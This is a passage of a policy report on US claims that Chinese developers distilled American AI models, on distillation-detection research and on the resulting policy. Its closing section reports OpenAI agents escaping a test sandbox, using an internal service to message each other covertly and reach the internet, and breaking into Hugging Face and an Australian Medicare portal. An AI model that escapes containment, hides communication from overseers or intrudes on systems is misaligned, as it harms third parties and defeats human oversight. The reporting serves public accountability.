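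DeepSeek described those stages too. Before starting R1's reinforcement learning, it collected "thousands" of long reasoning examples, partly by "directly prompting models to generate detailed answers". That passage does not name the models. Stanford CRFM credited DeepSeek with explaining elsewhere how its own models, such as V3, helped to generate data, but found that the company had not fully disclosed how it acquired the data that turned V3 into R1. Peer reviewers can ask for a clearer description, but they do not audit the training data.

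DeepSeek's strongest evidence is another model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, without the thousands of starting examples, and reported that R1-Zero learned to reason well, though its reasoning was hard to read. If this account is accurate, DeepSeek had a way to produce reasoning without first copying anyone's reasoning traces.

### Traces in the finished models

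Chinese developers usually publish their models' weights, so outsiders can look for signs of distillation without seeing any logs. This became important in July 2026, after Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude. Researchers objected that nobody had produced evidence, and some pointed to technical innovations in Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

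Some evidence has since come from *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 34 models from 11 developers write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models to name each text's developer without giving them a list to choose from. The three best detectors (two Claude models and one Gemini model) attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 to Claude.

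A detector may name Claude only because it does not recognise the real author. Desai and colleagues found that this explained most of the texts by open-weight models that the detectors attributed to Claude. But for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, the detectors also cited particular habits of Claude's, such as its dry wit. The detectors cited these habits much less often for earlier Kimi and GLM models. One of the detectors, Claude Fable 5.2, had correctly named Moonshot for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, the two releases before K3.

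Such an abrupt change is hard to explain by stray Claude text from the web, which would build up gradually. The change suggests that Moonshot trained K3 on a good deal of Claude's writing. It does not show how Moonshot got the text, which could have come from its own disguised accounts, a reseller or a dataset that someone else had collected. It is also not evidence about K3's skill at mathematics or coding.

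Anthropic counted far more exchanges for Alibaba and MiniMax than for Moonshot. Yet in the same experiment, the detectors attributed most texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and MiniMax's M3 to GPT, and found few or none of Claude's habits in them. This does not contradict Anthropic's report that both companies mainly wanted coding and similar skills, which a model can learn without picking up Claude's prose style. The agencies also named both GPT-5 and Claude among Alibaba's sources. Still, the result shows that a style test and a count of exchanges can give very different impressions of whom a developer has copied most.

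Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, worked with probabilities instead of style. They take a suspect model S, an earlier version R of the same model, and an answer y that a possible teacher wrote to a prompt x. For both versions they calculate ℓ, which measures how unexpected the model finds the answer, averaged over its tokens. The score is the difference:

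score = ℓ_R(x, y) − ℓ_S(x, y)

If the earlier version averages 1.2 on a teacher's answers and the later one 0.9, the score is 0.3. The researchers repeat this for many prompts and several possible teachers, and the teacher with the highest scores is the best match. The comparison with an earlier version is necessary because some teachers' text is easy for any model to predict.

In tests on models whose teachers were known, the method identified the right teacher for all 19 small models that the researchers had trained and for seven public models that others had distilled from R1. The signal appeared after as few as 32 training examples. It was harder to tell whether a model had been distilled at all. When the researchers set the threshold without examples from a particular teacher, accuracy on that teacher's students averaged only about 60%.

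They then tried the method on R1. OpenAI's o1 and an Alibaba model, QwQ-32B-Preview, ranked near the top of the possible teachers. They also tested for o1's unusual tendency to use special characters and found a very strong signal of it in R1. Stray web text is a weaker explanation here than for V3 getting its own name wrong, because o1 had been public for only about four months when DeepSeek released R1.

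This is the best public evidence that DeepSeek used o1's output, but it is weak. The researchers had to compare R1 with a much older and smaller DeepSeek model, so some of the signal could reflect general improvement. They called their findings on R1 a preliminary exploration that cannot support definite conclusions. When they ran the method on OpenAI's GPT-oss, the best matches were R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, which would suggest that OpenAI had copied Chinese models. They considered that result highly uncertain because they had no suitable earlier version for comparison. One of the six authors works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research, but the code is public and anyone can repeat the tests.

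Hidden reasoning traces also make copying harder to detect. When Rawat and colleagues gave their method only R1's final answers, it failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven public models. Many American developers hide their models' traces, so a negative result for Claude or o1 would not prove that a Chinese developer hadn't copied that model.

Other researchers are working on these weaknesses. An early paper, *Who Taught You That?* (2025), found that abstract patterns in a student's phrasing reveal more about its teacher than the exact wording does. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, developed a related method that needs only the models' current output and can leave the teacher unnamed when the evidence is poor. They found that a teacher's patterns of syntax survive later reinforcement learning,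 which commercial models normally undergo before release. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, trained extra models with and without a teacher's reasoning and used their behavior to estimate how likely a false accusation is. Their test caught every distilled model at a 2% significance level, but it involved only one small teacher and small students.

American developers could produce stronger evidence than any of these outsiders, because they know which prompts the suspicious accounts sent. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a distilled model answers questions from its distillation data with unusual certainty. Anthropic could choose prompts from its logs, mix them with similar ones that nobody had sent, and check whether a Chinese open-weight model responds differently to the two groups. A difference would connect the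 traffic to a finished model, which Anthropic's February post did not do.

A developer can also prepare by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical preference for certain words. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), the watermark passed from the teacher model to the student model trained on its output. It was detectable in about 80% of the student's texts, compared with about 1.4% when the teacher had no watermark. To avoid detection, the customer would have to notice the watermark and remove it before training.

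### How much does distillation help?

The NSA, CISA and FBI inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. But the same amount of data can be large for one stage of training and small for another.

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude amount to roughly 1.4 billion to 3.6 billion tokens. Stanford CRFM confirms that DeepSeek trained V3's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek then fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples. Fine-tuning is the later stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate good answers.

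| DeepSeek's training data | Amount | Size of the Claude exchanges in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training, in tokens | 14.8 trillion | 0.01% to 0.02% |
| R1 fine-tuning, in examples | About 800,000 | 19% |
| R1 fine-tuning, in tokens (Epoch AI's estimate) | 6.4 billion | 22% to 56% |

The same exchanges are therefore negligible compared with one stage of training but substantial compared with another. This compares only sizes. Anthropic did not date the exchanges, and DeepSeek wrote that it had generated about 600,000 of R1's examples with an earlier version of the model.

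Fine-tuning on a small amount of good data can substantially improve a model. Rawat and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 1,000 answers from GPT-oss-120b, and its score on a test of difficult mathematics rose from 39.8% to 53.4%. But in five of their 24 experiments, distillation did not improve the student model enough for them to keep it. The students were tiny and far weaker than their teachers. A Chinese developer whose model is already close to Claude in ability gains less from each answer, though it may still value help with a particular skill.

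The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. The figure covers only the final training run for V3, and DeepSeek itself said that it excluded earlier research. But including the price of the data would hardly change it. At $15 per million tokens, Anthropic's usual price for output from its Sonnet models, even 3.6 billion tokens would cost $54,000, or about 1% of $5.6 million. The agencies did not estimate the main saving, which would be the research and computing that DeepSeek would otherwise have needed to produce equally good answers.

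Toner was more cautious than the agencies. She told the Senate that public information does not show how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. She thinks it helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the main reason they can follow American companies so quickly. She called Chinese researchers "genuinely innovative" and warned against basing policy on the assumption that their progress rests only on theft. She also described other ways of acquiring American technology, such as hacking and the use of insiders. A jury had convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, in January 2026 of taking information that included details of the company's AI chips.

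Toner testified more than four months before the advisory, so the agencies may have known things she did not. But their published reasoning does not rebut her testimony, because a company can run a huge, well-organised distillation campaign and still owe most of its progress to its own engineers.

### Would the American lead be 12 to 18 months?

Anthropic claims that without copying, the American lead over Chinese developers would be 12 to 18 months. In July 2026 its head of national security policy estimated the actual lead at six to nine months. If both figures are right, Chinese developers have halved the lead by copying.

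SCSP's figures allow a rough check. They come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score. The best American model scored about 142 in January 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 163 by mid-2026, a gain of a little over one point a month. At that pace, a lead of 12 to 18 months would be about 15 to 22 points. Kimi K3 scored 158, five points or roughly four months behind Fable 5.

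Distillation alone does not easily explain how the gap has changed. SCSP estimates that it shrank from 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025. The agencies wrote that the campaigns had run since at least late 2024. If they began around then, they could have affected only the last few months of that period, but they may have begun earlier. The gap then grew to nine points by November 2025, when the agencies say Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax were also distilling American models. It might have grown more without distillation, and a shortage of chips may have held Chinese developers back. SCSP warns that the benchmark data cannot separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese engineering.

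Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting and blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This prediction could help to test whether distillation is the core of Chinese development. If it is, the American lead should widen once the companies shut distillation down. They have not done so, as Anthropic and the agencies both reported further campaigns after February 2026. The other way to find out would be to train the same model twice, with and without the American models' answers, but only the Chinese developers have the data for that.

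## What did the companies ask for, and what did they get?

OpenAI and Anthropic have won official backing for their claim that Chinese developers copy American models, along with promises of help to stop it. They have had less success on penalties and chip controls. By mid-October 2026 the government had not used its main trade blacklist against any Chinese developer for distillation, and it had both loosened and tightened its chip controls during the year. The two companies also wanted different things, and OpenAI's first formal requests did not concern copying.

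### OpenAI's submission of March 2025

On 13 March 2025 Lehane sent the White House OpenAI's proposals for a national AI plan (Lehane, 2025). He described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", and warned that Beijing could force it to manipulate its models to cause harm. He gave little evidence for "state-controlled". He pointed out that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand, but this does not show that the state runs the company.

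Lehane never mentioned distillation, although OpenAI had told the press six weeks earlier that it had evidence of the practice. He called R1 noteworthy as "a gauge of the state of this competition" and used its success to support requests on other subjects.

One request was for relief from state AI laws. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the states that year and argued that they would help China, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He wanted the federal government to shield companies from state rules on the security of the most advanced models, such as those in SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. In return, companies would keep federal officials informed about AI risks on "a purely voluntary and optional basis". He acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws.

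OpenAI also asked for freedom to train on copyrighted work. It says American law already allows this as fair use, the doctrine that permits some uses of a work without its owner's consent. Lehane asked the government to defend that position in policy debates and lawsuits, and to discourage other countries from imposing stricter rules on American companies. He argued that Chinese developers would use the data anyway, so if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

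His proposed limits on Chinese models were more tentative. Countries that wanted the easiest access to American chips might have to ban Chinese-made equipment, as well as models that "violate user privacy and create security risks". Lehane did not propose a general ban on Chinese models in the United States. He suggested that federal agencies approve AI tools faster if the supplier was incorporated in the United States and had a model ranked in the top 20 on a recognised test, conditions that OpenAI would easily have met.

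DeepSeek's success justifies some of these requests better than others. A cheap and capable Chinese model gives agencies a reason to consider which suppliers they trust. It is a much weaker reason to override state safety laws, since Lehane did not show that any such law had slowed OpenAI down or helped DeepSeek. He may have left out distillation because complaining about it would have been awkward in a document that defended training on other people's work, but OpenAI was also still reviewing its evidence at the time.

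### The requests about distillation

OpenAI's requests were milder than its accusations. In the February 2026 memo that accused DeepSeek of free-riding, OpenAI recommended that the government work with industry "to establish norms and best practices on distillation defenses", as Mahmood quoted it to Congress, which would help developers protect themselves without punishing anyone.

In its post later that month, Anthropic called for "rapid, coordinated action" by industry, policymakers and others. It named no bill or penalty, but it defended chip controls on the grounds that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips.

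However, when a Chinese developer collects Claude's answers, American data centres do the computing. CNAS points out that this frees Chinese developers' own limited computing power for other uses. The developer still needs chips to train its student model on the answers, and it needs more if the student has to write answers for Claude to grade. Chip controls can slow that work, but they don't stop anyone from collecting Claude's answers.

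In its June letter about Alibaba, Anthropic asked Congress to limit China's access to advanced American computing power and to clarify antitrust rules so that developers can share information about distillation, according to RANE (2026).

The antitrust request addresses a real obstacle to sharing information about false accounts. If Anthropic catches a network of them, OpenAI could use the same payment details and internet addresses to find the network on its own service. But competitors who exchange information risk breaking antitrust law. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that uncertainty about the law was limiting exchanges through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The article argues that narrow sharing would probably be legal, but that cautious company lawyers will hold it back without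 clearer guidance. Its author works for the Law Reform Institute, which has asked the government to issue that guidance.

There is a precedent in the 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Congress added legal protection the following year. Sokhansanj, who opposes treating distillation as theft, also supports a targeted antitrust exemption. It would need clear limits, because companies allowed to share information about suspicious accounts could gradually start agreeing on which customers to refuse.

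### Where OpenAI and Anthropic differ

Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict chip controls on China in 2025, but Anthropic pressed harder. It asked the government to control the H20 chip by name. A week later, OpenAI's Lehane wrote only that the controls "could" expand to chips used for reinforcement learning and for running models on a large scale.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed more clearly about chip exports to the rest of the world. Anthropic supported the Diffusion Rule and wanted to lower the number of chips that buyers could order without a licence. OpenAI wanted to keep the rule's three tiers but move many more countries into the top one and abolish national caps on computing power. Lehane proposed judging countries partly by the size of their markets, and hoped to expand American companies' share of those markets as far as possible. When the government dropped the rule in May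 2025, it removed both the caps that OpenAI opposed and the licensing system that Anthropic wanted.

The difference carried over into distillation. Anthropic presents copying as a reason to restrict chips, while OpenAI's president later called it a technical question.

### The White House memo of April 2026

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo on distillation known as NSTM-4. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) described the measures in it as the first major US response to the companies' complaints. Kratsios accused foreign entities, mostly based in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", and made four commitments:

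- to tell American AI companies who is trying to distil their models, and how
- to help the companies coordinate their defences
- to develop best practices with them
- to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable

The third commitment is almost exactly what OpenAI had requested ten weeks earlier. The second gave Anthropic part of what it wanted but did not settle the antitrust question, which Anthropic raised again in June. The fourth did not commit the government to any specific action.

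Kratsios did not adopt Anthropic's argument about chips. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the Washington think tank IAPS, argued that the White House still needed to address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips, and to add specific ways of holding copiers accountable. At a House hearing in January, lawmakers and witnesses had attacked the approval of H200 sales to China while the White House's top technology adviser defended it, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Members of the House were closer to Anthropic's position. In an April report on smuggling and distillation, the House Select Committee on China recommended two export-control bills, including the AI Overwatch Act.

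Soon afterwards, on 24 April, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

### The model theft bill

On 15 April Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. They wrote it to protect "closed-source, American-owned" models, which include the main products of OpenAI and Anthropic. American developers of open-weight models have less need of such protection, since anyone can already run their models.

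According to Just Security, the bill would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign entities had extracted capabilities from American models and who had supplied the false accounts. The government would publish a list of those responsible, report to Congress 30 days later and update the report every year for three years. The Commerce Department would then decide, through a committee's majority vote, whether to put them on the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell them. The president could also choose to freeze their property under the main law behind US economic sanctions.

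Supporters see this discretion as an advantage because the president could hold back sanctions while bargaining with Beijing. But even if the bill became law, Chinese developers might suffer only damage to their reputations.

The investigation might be the most useful part. Officials would have to examine how much each Chinese developer relies on distillation, which the accusing companies have not shown. They would also have to consult the companies whose models had been copied, so some of the evidence would still come from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the government would have to take responsibility for the conclusions.

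The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. It still had to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president, and Just Security said Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. It had apparently not become law by late November, when two House committees were still recommending that the government penalise copiers.

### The Entity List

A company on the Entity List can buy American technology only from suppliers that have obtained a licence, which the government rarely grants. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

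Distillation does not seem to have been the main reason for that approval. A senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services, and the committee acted before either company sent its 2026 reports. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had still not listed anyone for distillation by October.

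A listing might achieve little. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, is already on the list, but according to the House Homeland Security Committee, government testers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) judged in September 2026 that its newest open-weight model was the best at cyberattacks of any released so far.

### The House report of November 2026

The Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee published their joint report on Chinese open-weight models on 20 November. They began investigating in April because American companies were building these models into their products. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. They had consulted the leading AI developers and could draw on the agencies' September advisory about the copying.

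But only one of their five main findings is about extraction. The others are about the spread of Chinese models in American business, the models' low price, Beijing's strategy of making other countries depend on them, and their security risks. The chairmen compared the models with Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

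The committees grouped their recommendations under five headings:

| Heading | Pages | Match with the companies' requests |
|---|---|---|
| Build the American Alternative | 1 | Neither company's distillation requests included it |
| Know What Is Running | 3 | Partly fits OpenAI's 2025 warnings about relying on DeepSeek |
| Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses | 5 | Close to what both companies requested |
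| Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction | 1 | Goes further than OpenAI's request for best practices |
| Set Durable Rules and Work with Allies | 1 | Broadly fits both companies' calls for coordination |

The page counts are approximate and only a rough guide to priorities, but the committees proposed more on sharing information than on punishment.

"Build the American Alternative" is the heading that least suits OpenAI and Anthropic, because an American open-weight model that matched Chinese ones on price and performance would also compete with Claude and ChatGPT. The committees found that no such model exists. In the House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they expressed concern that American companies might have to choose between "expensive or proprietary U.S. models" and cheap Chinese ones.

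### What the measures would do for the developers' business

Cheap open-weight models threaten OpenAI and Anthropic whether or not their makers copied anything. By SCSP's figures, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was within about four months of the best American model. Businesses can download such a model and run it on their own computers or through any cloud provider, which limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge for similar work. The committees wrote that Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with state support while charging prices that American developers struggle to match.

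Better detection would protect future American models but leave K3 on the market. It would help the developers without harming American users of Chinese models, except for honest customers who lose their accounts by mistake.

A public list of copiers would probably have wider effects. A bank or an airline might avoid a listed developer's model even if using it remained legal, because its lawyers would worry about later sanctions. Some of that business would go to American developers.

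Freezing a Chinese developer's property could go much further. Just Security warned that it would affect payments, hosting and licensing, and raise hard questions for American companies whose products already contain Chinese open-weight models. An Entity List designation would be narrower, but American cloud providers would still have to screen their dealings with the listed company. If they stopped offering K3 as a result, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose a cheap competitor in their home market, though companies that had already downloaded the model would keep their copies.

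Chip limits could delay competitors' next models. Moonshot expects that losing all access to overseas computing could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more, according to people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule that took effect on 19 November makes such a loss more likely. Longer gaps would give American developers more time to sell each new model before a cheap equivalent appears.

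The companies' own defences may already have had a similar effect. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a very large model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. The release was late, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to one person familiar with the matter. Zhou describes one such safeguard, which stops Anthropic's users from editing the earlier part of a conversation to draw out Claude's reasoning.

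This is early evidence that distillation matters to at least one Chinese developer, but it comes from an unnamed source and concerns only one delayed model. On 23 November Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. If that is right, better engineering can make up for some of what the company has lost.

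### The double-standard objection

OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing, much of it without permission, and now object when Chinese developers train on those models' output. Critics see a double standard. In OpenAI's submission of March 2025, Lehane defended OpenAI's training on the grounds that its models "learn from the works and extract patterns" instead of reproducing them, but a developer that distils ChatGPT could say the same about its own training.

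OpenAI also drew opposite conclusions from the same rivals' behaviour. In 2025 Lehane argued that American authors should not be able to keep their work out of training, because he predicted that Chinese developers would ignore copyright. In 2026 OpenAI complained that Chinese developers ignored its terms of use, and asked the government to help stop them from training on its models' output.

Sokhansanj objects more generally to giving developers broad new rights over their models' output. He writes that developers have benefited from open-source software, published research and their users' data, and that such rights would concentrate AI in a few companies. He wants policy to stop fraudulent access without restricting legitimate competition.

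One reply is that the Chinese developers accused of copying used false accounts after American companies had refused to serve them. This does differ from reading a public web page, and it supports measures against fake accounts and the resellers who supply them, but not a property right in everything that Claude or ChatGPT writes.

OpenAI's customers agree to its terms of use, whereas most authors never had a contract with the company. This difference helps OpenAI in a contract dispute, but it is a poor defense against the charge of unfairness, since nobody asked the authors to agree to a contract.

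A better reply is that a distilled model does the same job as the model it copies and may take customers from it, while OpenAI's training, according to Lehane, creates something new "without eroding the commercial value of those existing works". But many writers and illustrators believe that AI competes with them too. If the test is harm to the original's market, OpenAI has to show that its own models don't harm the market for the works they were trained on.

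The security argument for acting on a company's report of copying does not depend on whether that company has itself trained on others' work. An earlier Just Security article placed distillation within what US intelligence officials describe as a Chinese strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. A government acting on that concern still has to show that copying makes Chinese models more dangerous, and Sokhansanj wants the government's AI testing centre to study whether it does before Congress adopts stronger measures.

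### Did the reports cause the policies?

The order of events suggests the companies had some influence. OpenAI and Anthropic made their accusations in February 2026, and within ten weeks Congress had a bill and the White House had a memo. But Congress was already holding hearings on chips and China, and President Trump was about to visit Beijing, so officials had other reasons to take up the subject that spring.

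The content of the measures is better evidence than the timing. The three companies in the State Department's warning were the three that Anthropic had named in February. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI* quoted Kratsios as writing of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", and Anthropic had counted about 24,000. Moolenaar, who co-sponsored the bill, chairs the committee that received OpenAI's memo. The government said it had its own information, which may have pointed to the same companies, but it very probably used Anthropic's findings too.

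The evidence that the developers shaped chip policy is weaker. The administration approved H200 sales to China after Anthropic had spent almost a year arguing against selling advanced chips there. Officials restricted overseas computing in November 2026, five months after Anthropic's letter, but by then they could also draw on smuggling prosecutions and evidence that Chinese companies were renting chips abroad.

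### Is the motive purely commercial?

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai see the American campaign as a sign of unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. The House report partly supports this view, since the committees wrote more about the spread and price of Chinese models than about copying. The developers also have money at stake. Anthropic, for example, is planning a share sale, which Osmonbekov linked to the Alibaba dispute.

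Anthropic's treatment of Chinese-owned customers is evidence that its motives were not only commercial. In 2025 it stopped serving Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China, citing national security, and it says this cost it revenue. Some of those customers might have used Claude to build a competitor, which CNAS argues would cost an American developer more than the lost sales. A Chinese-owned retailer or shipping company, however, would have paid for Claude without threatening Anthropic's business, so fear of competition cannot explain refusing it. Anthropic may have found it easier to ban all of these customers than to work out which were harmless, but a company interested only in sales would have had good reason to try.

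The security argument has also worked against Anthropic. Two days after the date on the Alibaba letter, the Commerce Department restricted the company's newest models by imposing a licence requirement under export-control law. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) called this a significant new use of export controls and asked the department what it would mean for other American developers. There is no evidence that the letter prompted the decision. But a company that tells Washington its models are too important for China to copy gives officials a reason to control access to them, including for paying customers abroad.

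## How did the same companies report their own failures?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published a lot of damaging information about their own failures, and much of it is easier to check than their accusations against Chinese developers. But in most cases a victim, a competitor, outside researchers or journalists exposed the problem or prompted the company to look for it. Governments often learned late, and in several cases it is unclear whether the company told any government at all.

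Most of these cases involve AI agents, models that use tools such as web browsers to carry out tasks with little supervision. The table uses Australian dates for the Medicare breach.

| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | When a government knew | Who found it first | What the company withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | Unclear; OpenAI did not go to the FBI | Not public | The whole incident, until the press reported it in July 2024 |
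| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | July 2026 | 20 July | By 23 July | Hugging Face | Earlier warnings, until 26 August; the name of another affected service |
| OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | OpenAI | In public, that the agent had created a file |
| OpenAI's 19 published cases | Mostly May and June 2026 | Often months later | Not public for most cases | OpenAI, as far as is public | Names of some affected organisations |
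| Claude in four sets of outside systems | January to July 2026 | 24 July; August for the fourth | Not public | Anthropic | Victims' names and most transcripts |
| Claude in a UK government test | By August 2026 | Not public | From its own test | UK AI Security Institute | Its own analysis, still to come in September |
| Espionage using Claude | September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | During Anthropic's investigation | Anthropic | Names of the targets |

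### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from staff discussions. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024. It reported that OpenAI's executives had told employees at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but did not tell the FBI or the public because they reasoned that the hacker had taken no data about customers or partners and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

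The first is a fair reason not to alert customers. The second is weaker, because the FBI is better able than an AI developer to find out who a hacker works for. The hacker reportedly didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, so the damage may have been small.

This intrusion is the closest parallel to OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek, since in both cases outsiders obtained information about OpenAI's technology without permission. Breaking into private staff discussions is also more clearly unlawful than training on answers from a paid service. Yet OpenAI did not report the intrusion to law enforcement, whereas it was discussing DeepSeek with officials within days of R1's release. By 2025 OpenAI was larger and the government was more interested in AI, but OpenAI also had more to gain from talking about DeepSeek than from disclosing the intrusion.

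### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents regained internet access on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI staff to the agents' activity. They connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and told Hugging Face that day. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

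OpenAI went public within about a day of learning what had happened. It could hardly have stayed silent, because Hugging Face had already found one of OpenAI's internal server names during its own investigation. Still, OpenAI named itself quickly and said in its first announcement that one of its unreleased models was involved.

It is less clear what OpenAI told the government. The National (2026) reported that Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement. When the newspaper asked whether OpenAI had told federal authorities, the FBI declined to comment, and neither OpenAI nor the White House's cyber office had answered by publication. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports, citing Reuters' sources, that Hugging Face contacted the FBI before it heard from OpenAI about the attack. OpenAI told Reuters that its story contained several inaccuracies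 but did not specify them.

Michael Kratsios, who had issued the White House memo on distillation three months earlier, had received a briefing on the incident by 23 July, Rozen reported for Reuters. A White House official confirmed the briefing but did not say who gave it. It could have come from OpenAI, the FBI, or White House staff who had read the announcement. OpenAI had no clear legal duty to report the incident, because Congress has passed no law on reporting AI incidents and LawAI, a legal research group, argues that the state laws probably didn't apply.

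On 31 July, Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, wrote to Sam Altman to ask for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were concerned that OpenAI's models had overcome its controls and that the company had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". They took their account of the incident from OpenAI's website and press reports, so the company had apparently still not briefed the subcommittee ten days after the announcement. In February, by contrast, OpenAI had sent the House China committee a memo about DeepSeek.

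### What OpenAI left out at first

OpenAI (2026) titled its announcement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". It wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity "internally", which was true of the activity on OpenAI's own systems. A paragraph later, it acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its own side.

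A more serious omission concerned earlier warnings. The agents had misused an internal service for downloading software packages, both to exchange messages and to reach the internet, and OpenAI's staff had seen signs of this several times:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in the same kind of hacking test, who were using the service as a message board, but advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
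- On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed two days later.

The 21 July announcement included none of this. OpenAI may not yet have linked the May and June warnings to the breach, but its security staff had handled the July episode only two weeks earlier. Other companies soon pressed for more detail. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that Greg Brockman had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was continuing.

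OpenAI published its full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. It called the breach a "warning shot", disclosed the late-May observation and said that the leaders who handled the July episode had not understood what the messages meant. It also quoted the agents' reasoning, including passages in which they recognised that they were probably acting without authorisation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

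OpenAI deserves credit for this, because nobody outside the company could have reconstructed what its staff knew in May and June. But only the longer technical report includes the worst detail, which is that staff noticed the agents' messages on 27 June and let the test continue. The timeline in the August summary skips from 26 June to 4 July.

OpenAI also left out a fact that did not suit its arguments about China. It wrote that Hugging Face had investigated the attack with "their own open-source models". The House letter cites a Business Insider story headlined "The Latest OpenAI Drama Made Chinese AI the Hero", which suggests that Hugging Face had relied on a Chinese model. The letter also raises the problem that American models' safeguards can stop defenders from using them to investigate attacks.

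### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It obtained public and non-public data. The government said the data included no personal information, and deputy prime minister Richard Marles called it "not particularly sensitive".

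Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

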